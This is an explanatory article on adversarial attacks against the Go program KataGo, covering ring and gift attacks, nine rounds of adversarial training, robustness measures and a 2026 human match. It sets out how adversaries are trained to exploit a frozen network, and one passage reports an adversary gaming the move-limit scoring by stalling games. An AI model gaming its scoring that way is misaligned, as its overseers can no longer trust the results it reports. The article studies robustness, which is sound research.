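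This adversary also did well against the December 2023 network, which it had never met in training. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of games, while the adversary trained to beat that network won 27%. KataGo was already weak against large rings in December 2023, but 1,098 GPU-days of adversary training had not found the better attack. The researchers guess that the December adversary settled by chance on a narrow strategy that was hard to improve. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that a network is sound.

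### The gift attack

To find other kinds of weakness, Tseng and colleagues started one adversary from an early copy of the cyclic-adversary, saved before it learned to build rings. They trained it against the December 2023 network, starting at 4 visits per move and increasing in steps to 512. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which they estimate KataGo becomes superhuman.

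It wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones. Here is a simplified corner, with KataGo playing White. The bottom row and the left column lie on the edge of the board, and the rest is left out:

```
B B W W
* W + W
```

White's stone in the bottom row has two liberties, marked with an asterisk and a plus sign. White can make it safe by playing at the plus sign. If White plays at the asterisk instead, the two white stones share one liberty, and Black captures both by playing at the plus sign. Black's new stone then has a single liberty, on the point where White's first stone stood. White can't capture it back immediately, because that would recreate the board as it was before the gift, which superko forbids. White has to play elsewhere first, which gives Black time to connect the stone.

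Players call this pattern "sending two, returning one". The adversary arranges the surrounding stones so that the capture brings one of its dead groups back to life, and KataGo loses the game. The variant of superko that considers whose turn it is would allow the recapture, because it was White's turn before the gift and would be Black's turn after the recapture.

The mistake surprised the researchers, because KataGo has trained with superko and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. But that input covers only the current position, and when KataGo makes the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away. The network would have to predict it, or the search would have to explore that line of play. The gift would be pointless even without superko, since the exchange would only restore the earlier board.

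More search weakens this attack faster than it weakens the ring attacks. FAR AI explains that the attacker must create a position in which KataGo makes the gift and also searches too little nearby to see the consequences. This takes more precision as KataGo's visits increase. Pelrine copied the attack in a game against the December 2023 network, but KataGo was limited to one visit per move. After the researchers reported the weakness, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the adversary's positions, so the training on rings probably did not cause the weakness.

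The adversary nearly learned to exploit the scoring instead. To save time, the researchers ended any training game that reached 900 moves on the full board and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights, and at one point 59% of them reached the limit. The researchers feared that it would learn to stall in positions that counted as wins when play stopped but might be lost if play continued. They started to count games that reached the limit as losses, which cut their share to 22%. Then they made the penalty worse than that for the heaviest possible defeat, and the stalling stopped.

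### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's own training included only a small share of ring games, and Wu added new positions only after someone had found a new weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested a more systematic defence, *iterated adversarial training*, in which attacker and defender take turns to improve. They started from the 2022 network and the original cyclic-adversary, and repeated these steps nine times:

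1. They fine-tuned the victim on a mixture of games, 18% against a frozen copy of the current adversary and 82% ordinary self-play, which was meant to preserve its general strength. They stopped when its win rate against the adversary no longer rose.
2. They froze the victim and fine-tuned the adversary against it, until the adversary won most games at a set number of visits or had used up its budget.

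Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits per move against the adversary it was training on. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games from those rounds. But the victims rarely reached 100%, although the adversaries play poor Go, and the victims still lost often with very few visits. With 8 visits per move, the last victim won 49% of its games at the start of its final round of training and 74% at the end.

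The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight made little progress, so their victims could have seemed robust. The ninth-round adversary trained for longer and beat all nine victims. The researchers conclude that the earlier adversaries had become stuck. Against the final victim, the last adversary won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

That adversary had trained against the whole series of victims, which an outside attacker could not do. The researchers therefore trained a new adversary against the final victim alone, starting from the same early copy that had led to the gift attack. It also learned to build rings, which were long and had many of its stones one move from capture. It won 81% of its games when the victim used 512 visits, and 13% even when the adversary itself did no search. It won only 4% when the victim used 4,096 visits, and more training did not help.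 Another adversary, which started from the finished cyclic-adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and also failed against a victim that searched much more.

All the adversaries in the nine rounds attacked rings. They varied the ring's size and position and, most of all, the small group inside it, and the last one tended to use a minimal inside group. The victims had to learn to defend against these versions more or less separately, although a person would find them all about equally easy to defend against.

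The defence also made the network weaker in ordinary play. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The researchers had considered Go a favourable case partly because perfect play also resists attacks, so the two goals don't inherently conflict. It isn't clear how much of the lost strength came from the games against adversaries, because the researchers had also switched off several features of KataGo's self-play, including handicap games and varied komi, to keep the experiment simple.

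### Did KataGo become more robust?

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways, and the defences score differently on each.

A program is human-robust against a set of opponents if a person of ordinary skill, choosing some moves in its place, could not consistently and intentionally get a much better result. An all-knowing observer may bring the person in at any point in a game, so the person does not have to predict where the program fails. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's capture of stones that were already dead, which can save a ring by accident.

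The defence against the ring attacks is so simple that any hint a player gets from being asked to step in makes little difference. The player captures the weak group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. Against the gift attack, the player connects the stone instead of giving two away. The researchers estimate that an amateur would find the right defence virtually every time. Training has not brought any of the defended programs close to this standard.

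**Training-compute robustness** is the smallest amount of computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program in a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the program does. For a share of one half, it can't exceed the computation used to train the program itself, because an equally strong copy wins half its games. An experiment can only set an upper limit, since someone may find an attack that takes less computation to train. The researchers' figures in the table include the computation used to train any earlier adversary that a new one started from.

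| Network under attack | Adversary | Adversary's wins, by victim's visits | GPU-days | Share of victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 1,865 | 6% |
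| May 2024 | Large ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last of the series | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 1,401 | 5% |

The original adversary's share is 10% here and 14% in Wang and colleagues' paper, which used a minimum figure for KataGo's total.

KataGo's own defence hardly changed the attacker's share. The total GPU-days needed for an attack rose, but an attacker who already has the previous year's adversary only has to fine-tune it. The fine-tuning fell from 1,155 GPU-days to 1,098 and then to 293. The last figure is less than 1% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network.

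The nine rounds of training worked better. At 4,096 visits, only one of three adversaries could reliably beat the final victim, and it had used more than three times as much computation as the original adversary. However, much of that computation went into attacking earlier victims, so an adversary trained directly against the final victim with the same amount available might succeed sooner.

**Inference-compute robustness** is the rate at which a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more. For comparison, the researchers measured how much a program gains from extra search against a fixed version of itself. A program isn't robust in this sense if it needs more extra search to beat the adversary than to beat that fixed version.

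The defences brought the clearest gains at high search. The original adversary still won 72% of its games against a KataGo with ten million visits. Against the KataGo networks that had trained on rings, none of the later adversaries in the table won more than 56% at 65,536 visits, about 1/150 as much search. The gift attack and the fresh ring attack quickly become less effective as the victim searches more. But the strongest ring adversaries remained above the comparison line for every defended program, so a user can't rely on more search to make KataGo safe from them.

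### Known attacks are cheap to stop

Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs are easier to attack than to defend. They found a successful attack on every program they defended, usually with a small fraction of the compute used to train the program, and people could carry out several of the attacks by hand.

The same experiments show that stopping a known attack takes much less computation than developing it. In the first of the nine rounds, the victim needed only 14 GPU-days to learn nearly everything it would learn about the cyclic-adversary, which had taken 2,223 GPU-days to train. Over the whole series, the attacks used 18 times as much computation as the defences. The side that had trained last usually won, and the researchers always let the attacker train last and query a frozen victim as often as needed. This setup is a fair model of a network that people download and run unchanged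 for years, but a less accurate one of a program whose developer watches for new attacks and retrains it, as Wu did in February 2024.

The researchers suggest that if each attack takes little computation to stop, training against a large enough collection of attacks might stop them all. They see the obstacle as the computation needed to find enough different attacks, and they propose looking for attack methods that need less. They also mention training against a population of different opponents instead of a single copy of the program, and letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it. They tested none of these ideas.

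Whether a large collection would be enough depends on how many kinds of ring the network has to see before it generalizes. Wu is doubtful. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast conversation published in March 2026, he says that the hand-made positions "mostly" work and that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in such positions. The conversation may be older than the article, since the host describes the attack as a year or two old.

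Wu's reason is the number of combinations. A race between two groups depends on how many liberties each has, which liberties they share, the size of their eyes and any ko between them, and sometimes three or four groups take part. Each factor multiplies the number of cases, and a ring adds more. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is normally false, meaning that its owner will eventually have to fill it. In a ring, two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. Wu says people usually understand this after a few examples, while a network needs enough examples to cover the cases and can still fail on a combination missing from its training.

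The nine rounds support Wu's view, since each new version of the ring worked against a network that had just learned to handle the previous one. But they all descended from a single adversary and explored only a small part of the possible attacks. The amounts and kinds of training tried so far were not enough, but training on a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might still succeed.

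A fixed rule in the code, like the one that stopped the early passing, is not an obvious alternative to training. That rule worked because a pass is a single recognisable move, and Benson's algorithm could determine when to forbid it. Whether a ring survives depends on a capturing race that has to be read out move by move, and there is no comparably short exact test for the outcome.

### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

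The May 2024 network that lost to the large-ring adversary was the last of its design and was not KataGo's strongest even at the time. KataGo began releasing larger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because adapting their attack code would have taken considerable work.

KataGo's networks have changed a good deal since. The project's news log lists a strong network from March 2026, which an outside contributor trained mostly on KataGo's public data, using a different method of updating the weights. In April the same contributor and the company ZhiziGo followed with a much larger network, which KataGo began to use for self-play. Transformer networks came in the summer. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports much stronger analysis at the same speed, "with fewer misreads in complicated fights". That report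 is about customers' ordinary games, in which rings hardly ever occur.

Transformers may recognise rings better because they can relate distant points on the board directly, while the older design passes information between neighbouring points. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes ResTNet, which mixes the two kinds of layer and is aimed particularly at rings and ladders. According to Tseng and colleagues, it resisted a set of ring positions from Wang and colleagues' work better than an ordinary network of similar size, but was still vulnerable. That test used fixed positions, which the defences had already handled best. A transformer program that Tseng and colleagues trained lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits to an adversary fine-tuned against it, so the design alone does not remove the weakness.

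Their results don't show how the 2026 networks would fare against a new adversary. Those networks are stronger and have trained for longer than earlier ones, but the same was true of the 2023 and 2024 networks. To test this directly, researchers could freeze a current network, fine-tune one of the published adversaries against it, and count the adversary's wins at 4,096 visits and above. The training for such a test took 293 GPU-days in 2024.

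## What does a win under exact rules prove about a strategy?

AlphaGo's win in the game with move 37 and the adversary's wins over KataGo are equally valid. Each game has one winner, decided by the rules or by resignation, regardless of how anyone judges the play. But a result only shows how one player did against another. To evaluate one player alone, a researcher has to ask how it does against other opponents, including the one most likely to beat it.

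### Minimax value and exploitability

The *minimax value* of a game is the result that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In Go with a half-point komi, the minimax value of the empty board is +1 for Black if Black can force a win and −1 if White can. Nobody has proved which is true on a 19x19 board. A perfect player who takes each colour half the time averages at least 0, because they win every game with the favoured colour.

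*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), by Timbers, Bard and colleagues at DeepMind, defines it using the *best response*, the opponent that does best against the strategy. In Go, a program's exploitability is the average result of its best response over both colours. It ranges from 0, for perfect play, to 1.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out in full. The table gives the average result of the strategy in each row, counting a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1.

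| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of the others | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| A third of each, at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax value is 0, and among these strategies only the even random mixture guarantees it. A strategy's exploitability is its worst result with the sign reversed, so it is 1 for "always rock" and 0.25 for the player who favours rock.

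In a hypothetical rock-paper-scissors club, one member always plays rock and the other nine always play scissors. The rock player beats everyone else and is the favourite for any tournament. A newcomer who always plays paper beats the favourite and loses to the other nine. The newcomer's strategy is just as exploitable as the favourite's, and its win shows only that the favourite plays too much rock.

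In Go, such cycles can exist only among imperfect players. Both players see the whole board and take turns, so a perfect player doesn't need to be unpredictable, and nobody can beat a perfect player who has the favoured colour.

### Exploitability in Go

Suppose a program always answers the same moves in the same way, and that Black wins under perfect play. If the program ever loses a game as Black, its opponent can repeat the same moves and win every time. As White, the program always loses to perfect play. The best response therefore wins every game with both colours, and the program's exploitability is 1. If the program never loses as Black, its exploitability is 0, so no other value is possible.

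KataGo's search is partly random, so replaying a won game against it may not produce another win. But people have beaten other programs in a similar way. In a comment on the 2023 LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers behind the adversary described earlier exploits in which someone found a game that a bot had lost and replayed its key parts.

We therefore learn little about a Go program from the exact figure. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses, because perfect play is out of reach. They did not know how much computation it would take to find one, or whether exploiting it would require a long memorised sequence or a plan that works in many games.

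Any opponent that beats a program sets a lower limit on the program's exploitability. If the opponent plays both colours equally often and wins a share *w* of its games, the program's exploitability is at least 2*w* − 1. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which gives a minimum of 0.95, and 72% at ten million visits, which gives 0.44.

With unlimited search, KataGo would examine every line and play perfectly. To see how far KataGo is from that, Wang and colleagues took five games that the adversary had won against it at a million visits per move. In each game, they found the last position where KataGo could still have won and gave it a billion visits to choose a move. It chose a losing move in all five.

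### What the adversary's wins established

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. Its wins show that KataGo has a weakness, not that the adversary plays Go well.

The strategy sometimes beat other programs too. Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo at settings they estimate to be superhuman. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted its opponents' moves. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine did better playing the strategy himself. FAR AI lists a win against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move and six wins in nine games at 4,096.

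David Wu set out a theory under the LessWrong post about what these programs share. Each layer of KataGo's older network design passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network probably learned to pass partial counts along its stones, with each point adding its own liberties. This works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the counts can travel around the loop and include the same liberties two or three times, so a group with three liberties may appear to have nine. A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training put little pressure on the network to learn such a method.

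The post's author doubted this, because KataGo can solve simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. When he edited misjudged positions to break the ring, the misjudgement disappeared, even though the inside group was still surrounded. He is more than 70% confident in the general explanation. Measurements inside the network loosely fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues compared a ring with an almost identical position in which one stone broke the ring, and found a clear difference in a few channels of layer 26. KataGo's later training on rings changed the same channels.

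### Self-play wins by the same standard

Wins in self-play need to be interpreted as carefully as the adversary's wins. A rock-paper-scissors program that trains only to beat its latest version would move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version would beat the one before, but the program would never improve. Wang and colleagues note that some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but practical self-play has no such guarantee in games that contain cycles like this. They also cite an argument by Czarnecki and others that cycles in games like Go become rarer as players get stronger. If so, a program that keeps beating its earlier versions is usually getting better at Go in general.

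KataGo's test for a new network, 100 wins in 200 games, shows only that it can match the previous one. Games against opponents that had no part in the training are better evidence. AlphaGo Zero beat a program that had learned from human games, and ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals. Even a perfect record leaves the size of the advantage uncertain. Wang and colleagues calculate that ELF OpenGo's 20 wins show with 95% confidence only that its chance of winning a game was above about 83%.

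Their estimate of KataGo's strength starts from those 20 games. They assume that ELF OpenGo, at 80,000 visits per move, would win at least 90% of its games against the best human. They add up the rating differences from ELF OpenGo to the first strong KataGo network, and then to the 2022 network. This gives the 2022 network a rating of about 4,500 Elo points at 512 visits per move. The best human was rated 3,845 and should win about two games in a hundred against it.

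This calculation assumes that ratings are transitive, as Wang and colleagues note. The assumption is reasonable for opponents who play ordinary good Go, but it fails for the adversary. Its 97.3% win rate would put it about 620 points above KataGo at 4,096 visits, and far above any human, yet its rank on KGS was that of a novice. Even its 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo overstates its strength. One of the researchers calculated that a player with that win rate against the world's top human would rank among the best 250 professionals.

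### An independent attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues attacked their private copy of AlphaZero with a method much like victim-play. They first tried it on games small enough that the best response can be calculated exactly, including simple forms of poker. In those games, it usually achieved at least 95% of what the best response would.

One study compared two AlphaZero Go agents that both searched 800 visits per move. The first learned its value estimates from the final results of games, as AlphaZero normally does. The second learned them from estimates made 25 moves later, and it won about 77% of the games between the two. The attacker won roughly 20% of its games against the first agent and 40% against the second. A developer who chose between them by direct matches would have picked the agent that lost more often to the attacker. However, these win rates are lower limits on how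 often each agent can be beaten, and a better attack might have reversed the order.

A better attack did change the figures. Timbers and colleagues raised the victim's search from 1 visit to 800 in seven steps, and report a result of "around 90%". Wang and colleagues read the win rates off the paper's graph as 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits. At those rates, the copy's exploitability is at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 at 800 visits.

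The result supports the KataGo work because another team, attacking another program, also found that an attacker trained against a frozen opponent could beat an AlphaZero-style player that searched. The support is limited, though, because the paper doesn't describe how the attacker won at Go, so the attacker might not have used rings. The paper also doesn't include games between the attacker and people or other programs, so we can't rule out that the attacker simply played better Go. This seems unlikely, since the attacker had trained for 100,000 updates and AlphaZero for 800,000.

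The copy may not have been superhuman either. Wang and colleagues' wide range for its strength comes from comparisons with three opponents. The comparison with GnuGo, an old and weak program, suggested that the copy ranked in the world's top 300. The comparison with Pachi, a stronger program, suggested a level between the top 100 and almost the best human. A chain of results leading back to AlphaGo's 2016 match put the copy slightly above Lee Sedol. Like the KataGo estimate, each comparison assumes that ratings are transitive.

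### The dispute over "superhuman"

The LessWrong post appeared in February 2023 as *Go has been un-solved*. Readers objected that nobody had ever solved 19x19 Go the way programs have solved small boards. The author changed the title to say that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, on the grounds that strong human players can reliably beat the best ones.

One commenter still found this misleading, because a program had discovered the strategy, using considerable computation, rather than people. The post's author compared this to ordinary chess preparation. A player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a flaw in one of his openings and wins with it has still beaten Carlsen. The author wrote that where the knowledge came from "isn't reflected in the match score", and that the score is what matters most.

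The commenter replied that if somebody could query a simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find a line that beats him, at some point the engine would deserve the credit for the win. The author accepted this for a freak trick, such as a particular pair of moves that made Carlsen play at random. But Pelrine had no engine to tell him what to play. He had to learn a general plan and work out how to apply it in each new position, as players do with anything a teacher shows them.

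The same commenter had also argued that only one program had the weakness, but withdrew the claim after the researchers described their results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* treats the misjudged rings as blind spots in programs that are otherwise superhuman. By 2024 the research team had started to say "typically superhuman", as Adam Gleave told Scientific American in *Can AI Be Superhuman?*. In the same article, Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

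There are good reasons to call these programs superhuman in ordinary play. Professionals who play normally against them almost never win. Anyone could also download KataGo, play the same network repeatedly and change strategy after each loss, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its trouble with ring-shaped groups of stones between its release in 2019 and their attack. The other side can answer that this only reflects what people knew before 2022. The attack has been public since then, and a strong amateur can learn it.

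The two sides agree on nearly all the facts. They differ on whether "superhuman" describes a program's play against its usual opponents or against the best-prepared human it could face. Wu's wording is the most accurate because it covers both cases. The post's title overstates its case because it denies the programs' strength in ordinary play, which nobody in the discussion disputed. But calling the programs "superhuman" without qualification also misleads, because readers will reasonably take it to mean that no person can beat them consistently, which was false of KataGo in 2022.

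### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

A match in Seoul in July 2026, held to mark ten years since Lee's match with AlphaGo, gives some idea of KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world, played three games with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds per move. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, in which it can reportedly examine 26,000 variations.

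| Game | Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

In the first game, Shin's estimated chance of winning was above 99% before he made a serious mistake in the lower right corner. In the third, it never fell below 95%.

Shin started each game about 18 points ahead and finished the two he won with leads of 4.5 and 11.5. KataGo gained roughly 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third, and he won because the handicap was larger than that. Before the match, he said it was currently impossible to beat a program in an even game.

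He doesn't seem to have used any known weakness. The Korea Times writes that he studied KataGo for months beforehand, which could have included its blind spots, but none of the three reports mentions a ring or any other known attack. In the second game, he played more than 50 moves of a complicated standard opening without a mistake. On move 102 he split a large white group in the centre and won the fight that followed, whereas a ring attack lets the program's stones link up. In the third game, he avoided complicated fights and built territory. His margins were also small, while capturing a ring usually wins by dozens of points.

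Shin noticed a different weakness in KataGo, which he said seemed "too perfect" and didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. This fits its search, which evaluates moves against good replies and so rates gambles poorly. A program that modelled Shin's likely mistakes, as the adversary modelled KataGo's, might have done better from behind, so the match may understate how far a program could outplay him.

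Three games are also too few to determine the right handicap. Two wins in three are consistent with a true winning chance anywhere from about 10% to 99%. Many experts had thought Shin would do well to win even once, and some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones. Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and that his result did not compare with Lee's single win on even terms.

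Shin, the best player in the world, took two stones and came out slightly ahead, while Pelrine, an amateur, gave a KataGo bot nine stones in 2023 and won with the ring attack. KataGo has trained on ring positions since then, and the match reports don't name the network that Shin faced, so we don't know whether the ring attack would have beaten it too.
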